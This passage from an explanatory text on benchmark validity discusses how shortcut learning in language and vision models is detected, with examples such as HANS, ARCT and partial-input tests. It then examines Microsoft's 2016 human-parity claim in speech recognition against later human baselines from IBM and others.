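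Today's language models can also score well on partial input by recalling facts from training rather than using a shortcut. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted the passages meant to supply the answers to 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test. The models kept 64 to 89 per cent of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording of the questions probably contained few clues. More likely, the language models had already learned the medical facts. That still makes BioASQ a poor test of reading, but the fault is different from having clues in the wording.

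### Altered and balanced items

Instead of deleting information, researchers can keep the whole item and change it so that the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. The best-known test of this kind in language is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It targets three shortcuts for deciding that one sentence follows from another:

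| Shortcut: accept the hypothesis if ... | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| all its words occur in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

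McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates, with the shortcut giving the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. They then tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84 per cent on MultiNLI's own test. All four were nearly always right where the shortcut was right, but where it was wrong their accuracy was below 10 per cent in most cases, although guessing would have given 50 per cent.

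A score far below chance is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a score at chance. A model that was guessing about the sentences should have been right about half the time, so one that was wrong nine times out of ten must have been following some rule that reliably led to the wrong answer.

The items were harder than usual for people too, but people made different mistakes. Crowd workers averaged 76 per cent, compared with 92 per cent on MultiNLI in an earlier study, and three linguists averaged 97 per cent. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75 per cent) or not (77 per cent), so they don't seem to have been using the shortcuts.

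McCoy and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training data. MultiNLI's training set had 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. When they enlarged the training set by about 8 per cent, with 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS, most of the models did very well on HANS. Some of the improvement probably came from a new shortcut. In one run, the only passive sentences in the added examples were ones whose hypotheses didn't follow. BERT then got every passive whose hypothesis did follow wrong, perhaps because it had learned to reject passives in general.

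Another altered test was the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, and the model must choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77 per cent, just below the 80 per cent average for untrained people.

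In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) first ran a partial-input baseline. Given only the two assumptions, without the claim or reason, BERT reached 71 per cent in its best run. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other assumption becomes the right one. Every assumption is therefore right in one version and wrong in the other, so any rule that uses only the assumptions must score 50 per cent. BERT, trained on unbalanced data, averaged 50 per cent on the balanced test and never exceeded 53 per cent.

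Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The balanced test supports this well for the models they trained. But they had only 1,210 training examples, so the result is little evidence of what BERT could have learned from a better dataset.

Goyal and colleagues balanced VQA in a similar way. For each question they asked people to find a second, similar photograph for which the answer would be different. Workers managed this for most questions, though for 22 per cent of them none of the 24 photographs on offer would do. Models trained on the old data then did worse:

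| Model | Original test | Balanced test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | −6.8 points |
| 2016 competition winner | 60.4% | 54.2% | −6.1 points |

The winner's score fell about as much as that of the model that never saw an image, so its lead hardly changed. This suggests that most of the fall came from losing the benefit of lucky guesses, and that the winner did make some real use of the images.

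These results date from 2016 to 2019 and come from small, old models, but models of the same kind still fail in the same way. *UNMASK* (2026) reran the test and reports that BERT with standard training averaged 9.5 per cent on the HANS items where word overlap misleads, though results varied widely between runs. The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" on 94.7 per cent of HANS, although that is the right answer for only half of the items. For large language models, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested a wider set of shortcuts, including the three in HANS, and found that putting a few worked examples in the prompt wasn't enough to prevent shortcut use. It suggested that having models reason step by step might help more. Newer models do much better on at least some inference items without clues, as a later experiment shows.

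The main weakness of altered tests is that somebody has to think of the shortcut first. HANS tests for three shortcuts, so a model that passes it could still be using a different one.

### Data from another source

Testing on independently collected data can reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, because a new source usually lacks some of the accidental regularities of the old one. Scans from new hospitals revealed the pneumonia detector's shortcut. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the detector could identify the hospital system with nearly perfect accuracy.

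A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much this can be worth. Suppose that hospital A supplies 1,000 scans, of which 300 show pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, of which 10 do. A network knows nothing about lungs and gives every scan from A a higher risk score than every scan from B. A common measure of such a network is the chance that a random scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random scan without it, counting ties as half. On the pooled scans:

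- The pneumonia scan is from A and the clear scan is from B: 300/310 × 990/1,690 = 57 per cent of pairs. The network ranks them correctly.
- Both scans are from the same hospital: 42 per cent of pairs. The network ties them, which earns 21 points.
- The pneumonia scan is from B and the clear scan is from A: about 1 per cent of pairs. The network ranks them wrongly.

The network scores 78 per cent overall, which makes it look like a moderately useful detector, but it scores only 50 per cent within either hospital, the same as guessing. A developer could have found the shortcut without any new data by scoring each hospital separately.

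Testing on a new dataset will not always expose a shortcut, because two datasets can share one. Negative words are associated with the contradiction label in both SNLI and MultiNLI, since crowd workers wrote both in much the same way. A model that relied on those words could do well on one dataset after training on the other.

When the score does fall, the cause may be hard to identify. A new hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients and doctors who diagnose differently. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the old data from the new. If it succeeds, the two datasets differ, but this doesn't show whether the difference matters for the task. The pattern of errors can be more informative. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes a fake-news classifier trained on data where fake articles were over three times as long as genuine ones. It then labelled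 99.7 per cent of a second, balanced collection fake.

### Inspecting what the model uses

To discover that the classifier recognised horses by a source tag, researchers used a method that works backwards from the model's output to calculate how much each pixel contributed to it. The resulting heat maps of horse pictures highlighted the tag in the corner.

A heat map suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove it, so the researchers then changed the pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and it answered "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car. This second step, an altered-item test, makes the case convincing, and the researchers used inspection to choose which alteration to try.

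For text, one can look up which training examples a model treats as most similar to a test item. Feng and colleagues did this with the BERT model that saw a hypothesis and one noun from the premise. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera", the model correctly answered "contradiction". The nearest training examples included a boy and a happy child smiling at a camera, each paired with a hypothesis about a child crying. The model had apparently learned that people near cameras tend to smile, which is a fair guess about photographs but not an inference from the premise.

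Inspecting the dataset can be as useful as inspecting the model. Niven and Kao looked at the arguments that were easy for BERT, noticed the word "not", and measured how much it could help. "Not" appeared in just one of the two assumptions in 64 per cent of the items, and choosing that assumption was right 61 per cent of the time. In the test set alone, that choice was right only 52 per cent of the time, so "not" could explain very little of BERT's 77 per cent accuracy there. Niven and Kao thought BERT was combining many weak cues, which would be much harder to spot by eye.

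Inspection has other weaknesses. Feng and colleagues point out that most such explanations replace a complicated model with a simpler one that behaves similarly on similar inputs, and the two can differ in the unusual cases that matter most. A person must also recognise the shortcut in the result. A tag in the corner of a photograph is obviously irrelevant to horses, but a heat map over a patch of lung could mean that the network is responding to the disease or to something else in the same place.

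### Does the model use the clue?

A partial-input baseline shows that the data contains a clue, but not that models trained on the complete items use it, though people often conclude that they must. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI items into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4 per cent on the easy items and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones, and they took this as a sign that the models relied heavily on the clues. But the clues that the classifier had found were no help on the hard items, and the model still scored about twice what guessing would give.

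Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested directly whether models rely on the hypothesis alone. They took items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed, leaving the hypothesis and any clues in it the same. In one item, the hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a lush green field, so the right answer is contradiction. The new premise puts her on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the right answer is entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the old answer and be wrong.

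RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, was mostly right on the 300 rewritten SNLI items:

| Original answer | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa also got about three quarters right on another 300 items from a related task. The SNLI items weren't easy, since a word-counting model that saw them in full scored only 16 per cent. RoBERTa had learned to use the premise, even though its training data was full of clues that would have let it answer without one. It scored 42 per cent on neutral items changed to entailment, where something still biased it towards the wrong answer. Srikanth and Rudinger overlook this result when they describe the accuracy as consistently above 70 per cent. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs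 with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated this kind of test on more tasks and datasets, and found that whether models rely on partial input depends on the task and the data.

The most recent evidence comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who tested eight large language models in November 2026. They deleted all the nouns from each item and measured how much of the model's above-chance performance survived:

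R = 100 × (altered score − chance) / (original score − chance)

Qwen3.8-27B, one of the eight models, scored 88.9 per cent on complete MultiNLI items, where chance is 33.3 per cent. With the nouns removed, it still scored about 68 per cent on sentences that people often find impossible to judge, so it kept 63 per cent of its above-chance performance (R = 63). The seven models that answered directly kept 36 to 70 per cent on MultiNLI, but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool strong models. The eighth, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers. It kept about as much on ANLI (38 per cent) as on MultiNLI (43 per cent), though on a smaller sample.

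The models might have done well on damaged MultiNLI items because they had seen the originals in training. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues. They tested the items complete, without nouns, and with nothing but nouns and verbs. The last version removes words such as "not" and "never", which carry many of the clues:

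| New items | Correct when complete | R without nouns | R with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI style | 98–100% | 50–75 | 42–59 |
| Without the usual clues | 93–98% | 37–57 | 62–74 |

Each model kept more of its performance on the MultiNLI-style items when the clue words were left in, and less when they were taken out. Grok 4.7 didn't take the last test. The reversal is good evidence that the models use the clues on damaged items, and they can't have memorised items that didn't exist when they were trained. But the first column of the table matters more for judging the models than the middle one. Given the complete sentences, all eight got at least 93 per cent right on items without the usual clues. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because a single volunteer checked most of the items and the two sets differed in length as well as in clues.

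So current models can exploit the clues in MultiNLI, and they can also do the task without them. A high score could come from either method, which makes MultiNLI a weak test of understanding even for a model that understands the sentences.

### Are the new items just harder?

A fall in score on new or altered items may look like evidence of a shortcut when the new items are just harder. The standard example is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues read this as little sign of fitting to the old test set. If developers had been tuning their models to its quirks, the most heavily tuned models should have fallen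 furthest and dropped in the ranking.

Recht and colleagues suspected that their photographs were slightly harder than the original ones. They had asked crowd workers whether each candidate photograph showed a given object, and had chosen new photographs whose rates of agreement matched those of the originals. When they instead chose the photographs with the highest agreement, models did at least as well as on the original test. Small differences in how researchers select photographs can therefore change the score by more than ten points.

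Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), argued that the matching itself had gone wrong. Only a limited number of workers judged each picture, so the recorded share was a noisy measure of how clear the picture was. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that workers recognise the object in a clear picture 90 per cent of the time and in an ambiguous one 60 per cent of the time, and that ten workers judge each picture. Now take only pictures that exactly eight of the ten accepted:

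| Source of pictures | Clear pictures in the source | Clear pictures among those with 8 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Old test set | 80% | 86% |
| New candidates | 40% | 52% |

The two selections have identical agreement, but the new one contains far more ambiguous pictures, because more of its eights came from ambiguous pictures that scored high by chance. After correcting for this effect, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. Both groups thought that the new pictures were harder, so they disagree mainly about how much of the fall this explains. Neither account changes the finding about the ranking. Later researchers have built on that finding by measuring how much better a model does on new data than its old score predicts, which is called effective robustness.

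Jiang and colleagues separated the two explanations in CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot has to complete five tasks in a row. The official test always starts the blocks in the same positions. Moving them to random positions from the range used in training cut the average number of tasks completed by X-VLA, a leading model, from 4.17 to 3.14. The new positions were no less familiar from training than the official ones. As a control, the researchers also drew new task sequences from the official generator and left the blocks where they were. This changed the average by at most 0.11 for any of the three models they tested. The large fall therefore came from the positions, and it suggests that the models had become too closely fitted to the official ones.

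A score can also fall because a model favours one answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MultiNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another of the models they tested, gave the same answer to 87 per cent of the items. Measured by plain accuracy, it kept only 22 per cent of its above-chance performance. After they corrected for its general preference for that answer, it kept 49 per cent, so about a third of the apparent loss came from that preference.

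Testing people on both the old and new items helps settle whether the new ones are harder, as it did for HANS. If people do equally well on both while a model does much worse on the new items, difficulty for people can't explain the model's drop in score. If people also do worse, the size and pattern of their errors give some idea of how much of the model's drop is due to harder items.

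## What did Microsoft measure when it claimed human parity in speech recognition?

In October 2016, Microsoft announced that its speech recogniser could identify the words in a conversation "as well as a person does". Xuedong Huang, the company's chief speech scientist, said, "We've reached human parity." The technology news site The Next Web ran the story on 18 October under the title *Microsoft's speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans*.

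*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared Microsoft's system with a commercial transcription service only on the NIST 2000 test, a standard set of recorded English telephone calls. Twenty of the test's conversations come from Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and the other 20 come from CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk freely.

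### From "Achieving" to "Towards"

In the original report, the machine and the professional transcribers both had a word error rate of 5.9 per cent on Switchboard. On CallHome, the machine's rate was 11.1 per cent and the transcribers' was 11.3 per cent. The researchers reported slightly better results for the machine in a February 2017 revision, and Microsoft announced a further improved system that August.

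Later that year, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2017) published the original work in a journal under a more cautious title, *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. They also revised the abstract, replacing the 2016 claim that their system "has reached human parity" with the claim that such systems "are approximating human parity", provided they have enough training data of the right kind. They described the human figure as an error rate "for commercial bulk transcription". The machine's results were the same as in the February revision, but by this time IBM researchers had measured lower human error rates on the same recordings, which Xiong and colleagues discuss.

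| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, October 2016 | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Machine, February 2017 revision and journal article | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Machine, 2017 system | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| Transcribers, as measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |

### The vendor experiment

Researchers had long cited 4 per cent as the human error rate on this kind of speech. Xiong and colleagues traced the figure to a "personal communication" with no published data behind it, so they measured the rate themselves.

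Microsoft was already sending recordings to a large transcription vendor every week. One transcriber typed out each recording from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected mistakes. One week, the researchers added the NIST test to the batch without comment. A batch contained dozens of hours of audio and the test lasts less than four hours, so it probably didn't stand out.

This was a good way to measure the service's normal accuracy, since transcribers who knew about the experiment might have taken extra care. But it didn't show how accurate people can be, because the transcribers had no special instructions and had to keep up with a commercial workload.

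The human transcribers didn't know the conventions of the NIST reference transcripts, so the researchers edited the human transcripts before scoring to remove systematic differences in style. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) admit in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that they did this partly by trial and error, which "effectively was 'cheating'" in the transcribers' favour.

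Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, rescored the human and machine transcripts from Microsoft's study using their own rules. They couldn't reproduce the original error rates, because Microsoft's researchers hadn't described in detail how they edited the transcripts. Under the new rules, the machine's error rate was 6.9 per cent on Switchboard and 12.9 per cent on CallHome, compared with 7.0 and 14.0 per cent for the transcribers. The machine was still slightly ahead, but the new rules had changed the error rates by much more than the tenth of a point separating it from the transcribers on Switchboard.

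The transcribers and the machine received the same audio, which the researchers had cut into segments of roughly one utterance, with only one speaker's side of the call. Separating the speakers made the words easier to hear, but the transcribers couldn't hear what the other person had just said. Because they worked on each utterance independently, they also had little chance to get used to a speaker's voice or vocabulary. Stolcke and Droppo acknowledge that this removed a potential human advantage, but point out that the machine's language models also treated each utterance separately.

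The conditions were not quite equal, though. The machine computed a numerical summary of each speaker's voice from everything that person said during the call, and its acoustic models used the summary to adjust to the voice. The transcribers had no equivalent. In early versions of the system, this adjustment generally reduced the error rate by a relative 5 to 8 per cent. If the final system benefited as much, the adjustment lowered its error rate on Switchboard by at least 0.3 percentage points, three times the machine's lead over the transcribers.

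### How the machine worked

The machine combined several neural networks of different designs. It transcribed an utterance in four steps:

1. Acoustic models analysed the sound. A hundred times a second, each one estimated how likely it was that the speaker was producing each of several thousand small units of speech. The researchers had trained these models on about 2,000 hours of transcribed telephone calls.
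2. The system searched for sequences of words that fitted the sounds. A simple language model, based on how often short runs of words occur in text, helped to narrow the search. For each acoustic model, this step produced up to 500 candidate transcripts.
3. Larger language models rescored the candidates according to how plausible they were as English. Some predicted each word from the words before it, and others worked backwards from the end of the utterance.
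4. The system combined the candidates from the different acoustic models in a weighted vote, choosing the best-supported word at each position.

If the sounds fit "we had a great time" and "we had a grey time" almost equally well, the acoustic models can't determine which was said, but a language model will give the first a much higher probability. For one acoustic model, a network called ResNet, rescoring the candidates this way lowered the Switchboard error rate from 8.6 to 6.6 per cent. Always choosing the best of its 500 candidates would have lowered it to 2.7 per cent, so the candidates usually included a better transcript than the one the system chose.

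The vote was also essential, because no individual network did as well as the transcribers:

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual network | 6.6% | 12.5% |
| Vote among four networks of one type | 6.0% | 11.6% |
| Full system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |

A vote helps when the networks make different mistakes, because the others can outvote one that is wrong. The researchers used a separate set of Switchboard calls to choose which networks to include and how much weight to give them, so this step did not tune the system to the test.

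### A difference of 21 words

The machine's lead on Switchboard in the revised report was 0.1 percentage points. According to Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, IBM's study of the same test, the Switchboard half has about 21,400 words. The lead therefore comes to

0.001 × 21,400 ≈ 21 words

Because both error rates are rounded, the real difference could be from almost nothing to about 43 words. For the original version of the system, Xiong and colleagues put the difference at about a dozen words. On CallHome, which has about 21,600 words, a lead of 0.3 percentage points is about 65 words.

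Xiong and colleagues applied three standard statistical tests and found no significant difference between the machine and the transcribers. The two may have been equally accurate, or the test set may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

Stolcke and Droppo's figures for individual speakers give a rough idea of how large a difference the test could have missed. Averaged over the 40 Switchboard speakers, the machine's error rate was 6.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The transcribers' was 6.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Speakers who were hard for one tended to be hard for the other, with a correlation of 0.65 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). The standard deviation of the difference between the two rates is then

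√(2.8² + 3.4² − 2 × 0.65 × 2.8 × 3.4) ≈ 2.65 points

Dividing the standard deviation by √40 gives a standard error of about 0.42 points for the average difference, and a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.8 points. So the machine could have been up to 0.9 points better than the transcribers or up to 0.7 points worse. This calculation is only approximate, because it gives every speaker equal weight, however little they said. But the result fits the word "parity" better than it fits the claim in the 2016 abstract that the system "edges past the human benchmark".

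### Did people and the machine make the same mistakes?

Stolcke and Droppo compared the errors directly and concluded that they were surprisingly similar.

Human and machine error rates for each speaker were correlated at 0.73 on CallHome. Leaving out two people who had briefly shared a telephone with the main speaker raised the correlation to 0.80. The machine had error rates of 37.5 and 64.7 per cent on those two because it treated all the speech at each end of the line as coming from one person. For most speakers, the same things seem to have made the speech difficult for both people and the machine.

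The most common errors also involved the same short words, such as "I", "it", "and" and "a". This is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks because, as Mansfield and colleagues point out, these words are among the most common in English, so they would appear near the top of almost any list of errors.

Stolcke and Droppo found one clear exception. The machine often wrote "uh-huh" or a similar word where the speaker had said "uh" or "um". It did this 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, compared with four and five times for the transcribers. The words sound similar, but speakers use "uh" to show that they haven't finished and "uh-huh" to encourage the other person to carry on. Human listeners can use intonation and context to tell them apart. The machine may also have learned from inconsistent examples, because most of its training transcripts were made with a quick, less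 careful method. These confusions added only about 0.2 percentage points to its error rate, but that is twice its lead over the transcribers on Switchboard.

A larger difference appears when the errors are sorted by type. These figures are for the October 2016 version of the machine, and rounding means that the columns don't all add up exactly:

| | Switchboard, machine | Switchboard, people | CallHome, machine | CallHome, people |
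|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 3.3% | 2.6% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| Missing word | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| Added word | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Total | 5.9% | 5.9% | 11.1% | 11.3% |

On CallHome, the transcribers left out about twice as many words as the machine, but the machine wrote the wrong word about 1.6 times as often. Xiong and colleagues suggest that professionals may prefer to leave out words they are unsure of, or may work too fast to catch everything. Mansfield and colleagues found that the differences in missing and wrong words were statistically significant in both halves of the test.

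Mansfield and colleagues also compared errors by type of word. Content words, such as nouns and most verbs, carry most of the meaning. On CallHome, the machine was 80 per cent more likely than the transcribers to get one wrong, and about three times as likely to insert one that nobody had said. The transcribers missed more than 13 per cent of conversational words such as "uh-huh", while the machine missed far fewer. Word error rate counts all these errors equally. Someone who wanted to know what the callers were talking about might well have preferred the human transcripts, even though the error totals were nearly the same.

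Stolcke and Droppo also ran an informal guessing game for four days at a speech-processing conference in 2017. Players saw the reference transcript of an utterance beside the human and machine versions, and guessed which version was human. The game used only utterances where the two versions differed and at least one contained an error. The researchers had told players about the "uh-huh" problem, and players learned the answer after each guess. Players guessed correctly 188 times out of 353, or 53 per cent, which is not significantly better than chance.

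Most of the players had some background in speech technology, so the result suggests that the machine's errors weren't obviously mechanical. But with 353 guesses, the true success rate could plausibly have been as high as 58 per cent. The players also had no audio, because of technical problems, so they couldn't judge which mistakes a listener might make. And they judged one utterance at a time, which makes a tendency to leave words out hard to spot. That may be why Mansfield and colleagues could find clear differences in transcripts that players could barely tell apart.

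### The 2017 system

IBM's researchers used a more careful procedure than Microsoft's vendor and measured a human error rate of 5.1 per cent on Switchboard. By that standard, the 5.8 per cent error rate of Microsoft's system was no longer parity. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) then reported that Microsoft had reduced its system's error rate to 5.1 per cent.

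Microsoft's researchers added another type of acoustic model, expanded the vocabulary from 30,500 to 165,000 words, and gave some of the language models access to everything both speakers had said earlier in the call. To address the "uh-huh" problem, they let the system learn a penalty for using such words, which lowered the rounded error rate from 5.2 to 5.1 per cent.

Microsoft (2017) announced the result on 20 August. In the announcement, Huang acknowledged that other researchers had measured a lower human error rate than Microsoft had, and said the team had now reached that lower rate.

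The new system could use earlier parts of the conversation, which the transcribers in Microsoft's own experiment could not, so comparing its 5.1 per cent error rate with their 5.9 per cent is not quite fair. IBM's figure is a better comparison in this respect, because its transcribers could listen to a speaker's whole side of the call. But the extra context may not have mattered much. In a test with one version of the system, it lowered the error rate on Switchboard only from 6.8 to 6.7 per cent.

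The August report had no result for CallHome. In a later conference version of the paper, the team reported an error rate of 9.8 per cent. They had added 25 hours of CallHome recordings to the training data and given them ten times the usual weight. The error rate was lower than the 11.3 per cent measured for Microsoft's vendor but well above the 6.8 per cent that IBM measured for its best transcriber.

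### What Microsoft's researchers claimed

The evidence supports the claim that, on calls between strangers, a research system trained on a large amount of similar speech made about as many errors as a professional transcription service doing its ordinary work on the same separate utterances. This is a substantial result, because the best systems of the mid-2000s were stuck at an error rate of around 15 per cent on Switchboard.

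The researchers did not claim to have matched the best that people can do. In the journal article, they called their human result "but one point on a continuum of possible levels of effort" and expected that more transcribers, training or checking would lower the human error rate. They also did not claim that the system could accurately transcribe every kind of speech. Microsoft named background noise and accents as remaining problems in both announcements, and said that understanding speech, as opposed to transcribing it, was still to come.

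The first announcement was nevertheless worded much more broadly than the experiment. "A person" could mean an attentive listener who had heard the whole call, and "a conversation" could mean a family talking over one another. Xiong and colleagues were more careful in the conclusion of their journal article, claiming comparable accuracy only for conversations between strangers. The system had also outperformed the vendor's transcribers on CallHome, but Xiong and colleagues conceded in a footnote that people could arguably do substantially better with more effort and context.

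## How accurate are people on the same recordings?

Human error rates on recorded telephone calls depend on how carefully people work, how much of the call they can hear and what the scorers count as an error. On the NIST 2000 test, professional transcribers' error rates ranged from 5.1 to 6.1 per cent on Switchboard and from 6.8 to 11.3 per cent on CallHome. A recogniser with a 10 per cent error rate on CallHome would therefore be more accurate than the professionals in Microsoft's experiment but less accurate than every professional in a later IBM study.

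### The old figure of 4 per cent

The old figure of 4 per cent comes from a 1997 review by Richard Lippmann, which compared people and machines on several kinds of recording. The figure rested only on a personal communication, so later researchers could not check which calls the transcribers had heard or how long they had spent on them.

Better evidence came from the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), an organisation at the University of Pennsylvania that prepares recordings and transcripts for researchers. Its staff made independent transcripts of calls from a 2003 NIST test in which, as on Switchboard, the callers were strangers. *What is Quality?* (Cieri, 2006) reported that two careful transcripts differed by 4.1 or 4.5 per cent, depending on which one served as the reference. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) gives the LDC's figure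 for quick transcription as 9.6 per cent.

Careful transcription took 40 to 50 hours of work for each hour of speech, according to *Linguistic Resources for Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text* (Strassel, 2004). It involved several passes over the recording and a final check by senior staff. Quick transcribers made a single pass and aimed to finish an hour of speech in about five hours.

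These figures measure disagreement, which differs slightly from error. When two people mishear different words, comparing their transcripts counts both people's mistakes. That may be why Cieri found less disagreement, 6.2 to 6.5 per cent, between quick transcripts and careful ones. A commercial service's transcripts differed from the careful ones by about as much. At the time, a US defence research programme required recognisers to reach an error rate of 5.6 per cent by 2007, which neither the quick transcribers nor the commercial service would have met.

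### The IBM and Appen study

Saon and colleagues at IBM, who were building a rival recogniser, thought the human error rate of 5.9 per cent reported by Microsoft looked high compared with the old figure of 4 per cent. They therefore had the transcription company Appen transcribe the same NIST test. Appen chose four native speakers of US English who had done good work on earlier projects, and taught them the LDC's transcription conventions, such as those for contractions and unfinished words.

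Three of them transcribed all the calls independently, listening to the audio three or four times. This took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of speech. The fourth, a senior transcriber, then spent up to two hours per hour of speech checking each transcript. The table shows their error rates, with those of Microsoft's vendor:

| | Switchboard, before check | Switchboard, after check | CallHome, before check | CallHome, after check |
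|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Transcriber 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Transcriber 3 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Microsoft's vendor | – | 5.9% | – | 11.3% |

Both results surprised Saon and colleagues, who had expected a rate closer to 4 per cent on Switchboard and one much higher than 6.8 per cent on CallHome. IBM's own recogniser had error rates of 5.5 per cent on Switchboard and 10.3 per cent on CallHome. The team concluded that machines had not yet reached human parity on this part of Switchboard but could, and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream".

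Microsoft's machine, with an error rate of 11.0 per cent on CallHome, was even further behind IBM's best transcriber. Over the whole CallHome half of the test, the gap comes to

(0.110 − 0.068) × 21,600 ≈ 900 words

The recordings last about 1.6 hours, so the machine made roughly nine more errors per minute than the transcriber. On Switchboard, the gap between 5.8 and 5.1 per cent is only about 150 words.

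Most of the gap between the two human error rates on CallHome, 11.3 and 6.8 per cent, seems to come from words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. They omitted "I" 73 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted it 20 times. They omitted the five words "I", "and", "it", "is" and "the" 272 times in total, compared with 82 for IBM's transcriber. That difference accounts for about a fifth of the gap.

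### Microsoft's reply

Stolcke and Droppo agreed that IBM had tried much more thoroughly to find the limits of human accuracy. But they pointed out that Appen knew about the experiment and actively took part, while Microsoft's vendor had treated the test as ordinary work. IBM's transcribers had also learned the conventions of the reference transcripts, and IBM took its headline figures from whichever transcriber had the lowest error rate on the test itself.

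IBM's researchers said their transcribers had access to entire conversations. Microsoft's transcribers heard each utterance separately. The extra context probably matters most when friends and relatives talk about people and events they both know.

Choosing the best transcriber by test score makes people look more accurate, just as choosing the best of several models on the test set does for machines. After checking, the three transcribers' error rates averaged 5.3 per cent on Switchboard and 7.4 per cent on CallHome, and reporting only the best transcriber lowered these figures by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. The same person did best on both halves, before and after checking, which suggests skill more than luck.

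The choice of transcriber matters on Switchboard because the scores were close. Before their transcripts were checked, the three transcribers had an average error rate of 5.7 per cent, almost the same as the machine's 5.8 per cent. The machine did better than one of them and worse than the other two, so it was about as accurate as a good professional working alone. The choice doesn't change the result on CallHome, where even the least accurate unchecked transcript had an error rate of 8.7 per cent, 2.3 points lower than the machine's.

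### Which baseline suits which claim?

IBM could have lowered the human error rate further by hiring more transcribers or letting them discuss the difficult passages. Stolcke and Droppo therefore ask how much human effort the comparison should allow. The right amount depends on what the comparison is for.

A company that wants to know whether software could replace its transcription service should compare the two, with the service working at its normal price and workload. Microsoft's experiment did roughly this, although splitting up the calls may have made the transcribers' work harder than usual. IBM's study provides a better baseline for the claim that a machine is as accurate as a careful, skilled professional. To show that a machine is more accurate than people can possibly be, researchers would need to compare it with several careful transcribers who had resolved their disagreements.

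None of these baselines measures how well people in general understand speech. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (Gref, Matthiesen and colleagues, 2022) notes that the public sometimes mistook 5.1 to 5.9 per cent for a general human error rate, though the researchers had proposed that range only for this set of calls. Transcribing also differs from listening. Mansfield and colleagues point out that transcribers miss "uh-huhs" that people in a conversation seem to use to judge when to speak.

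### What counts as correct?

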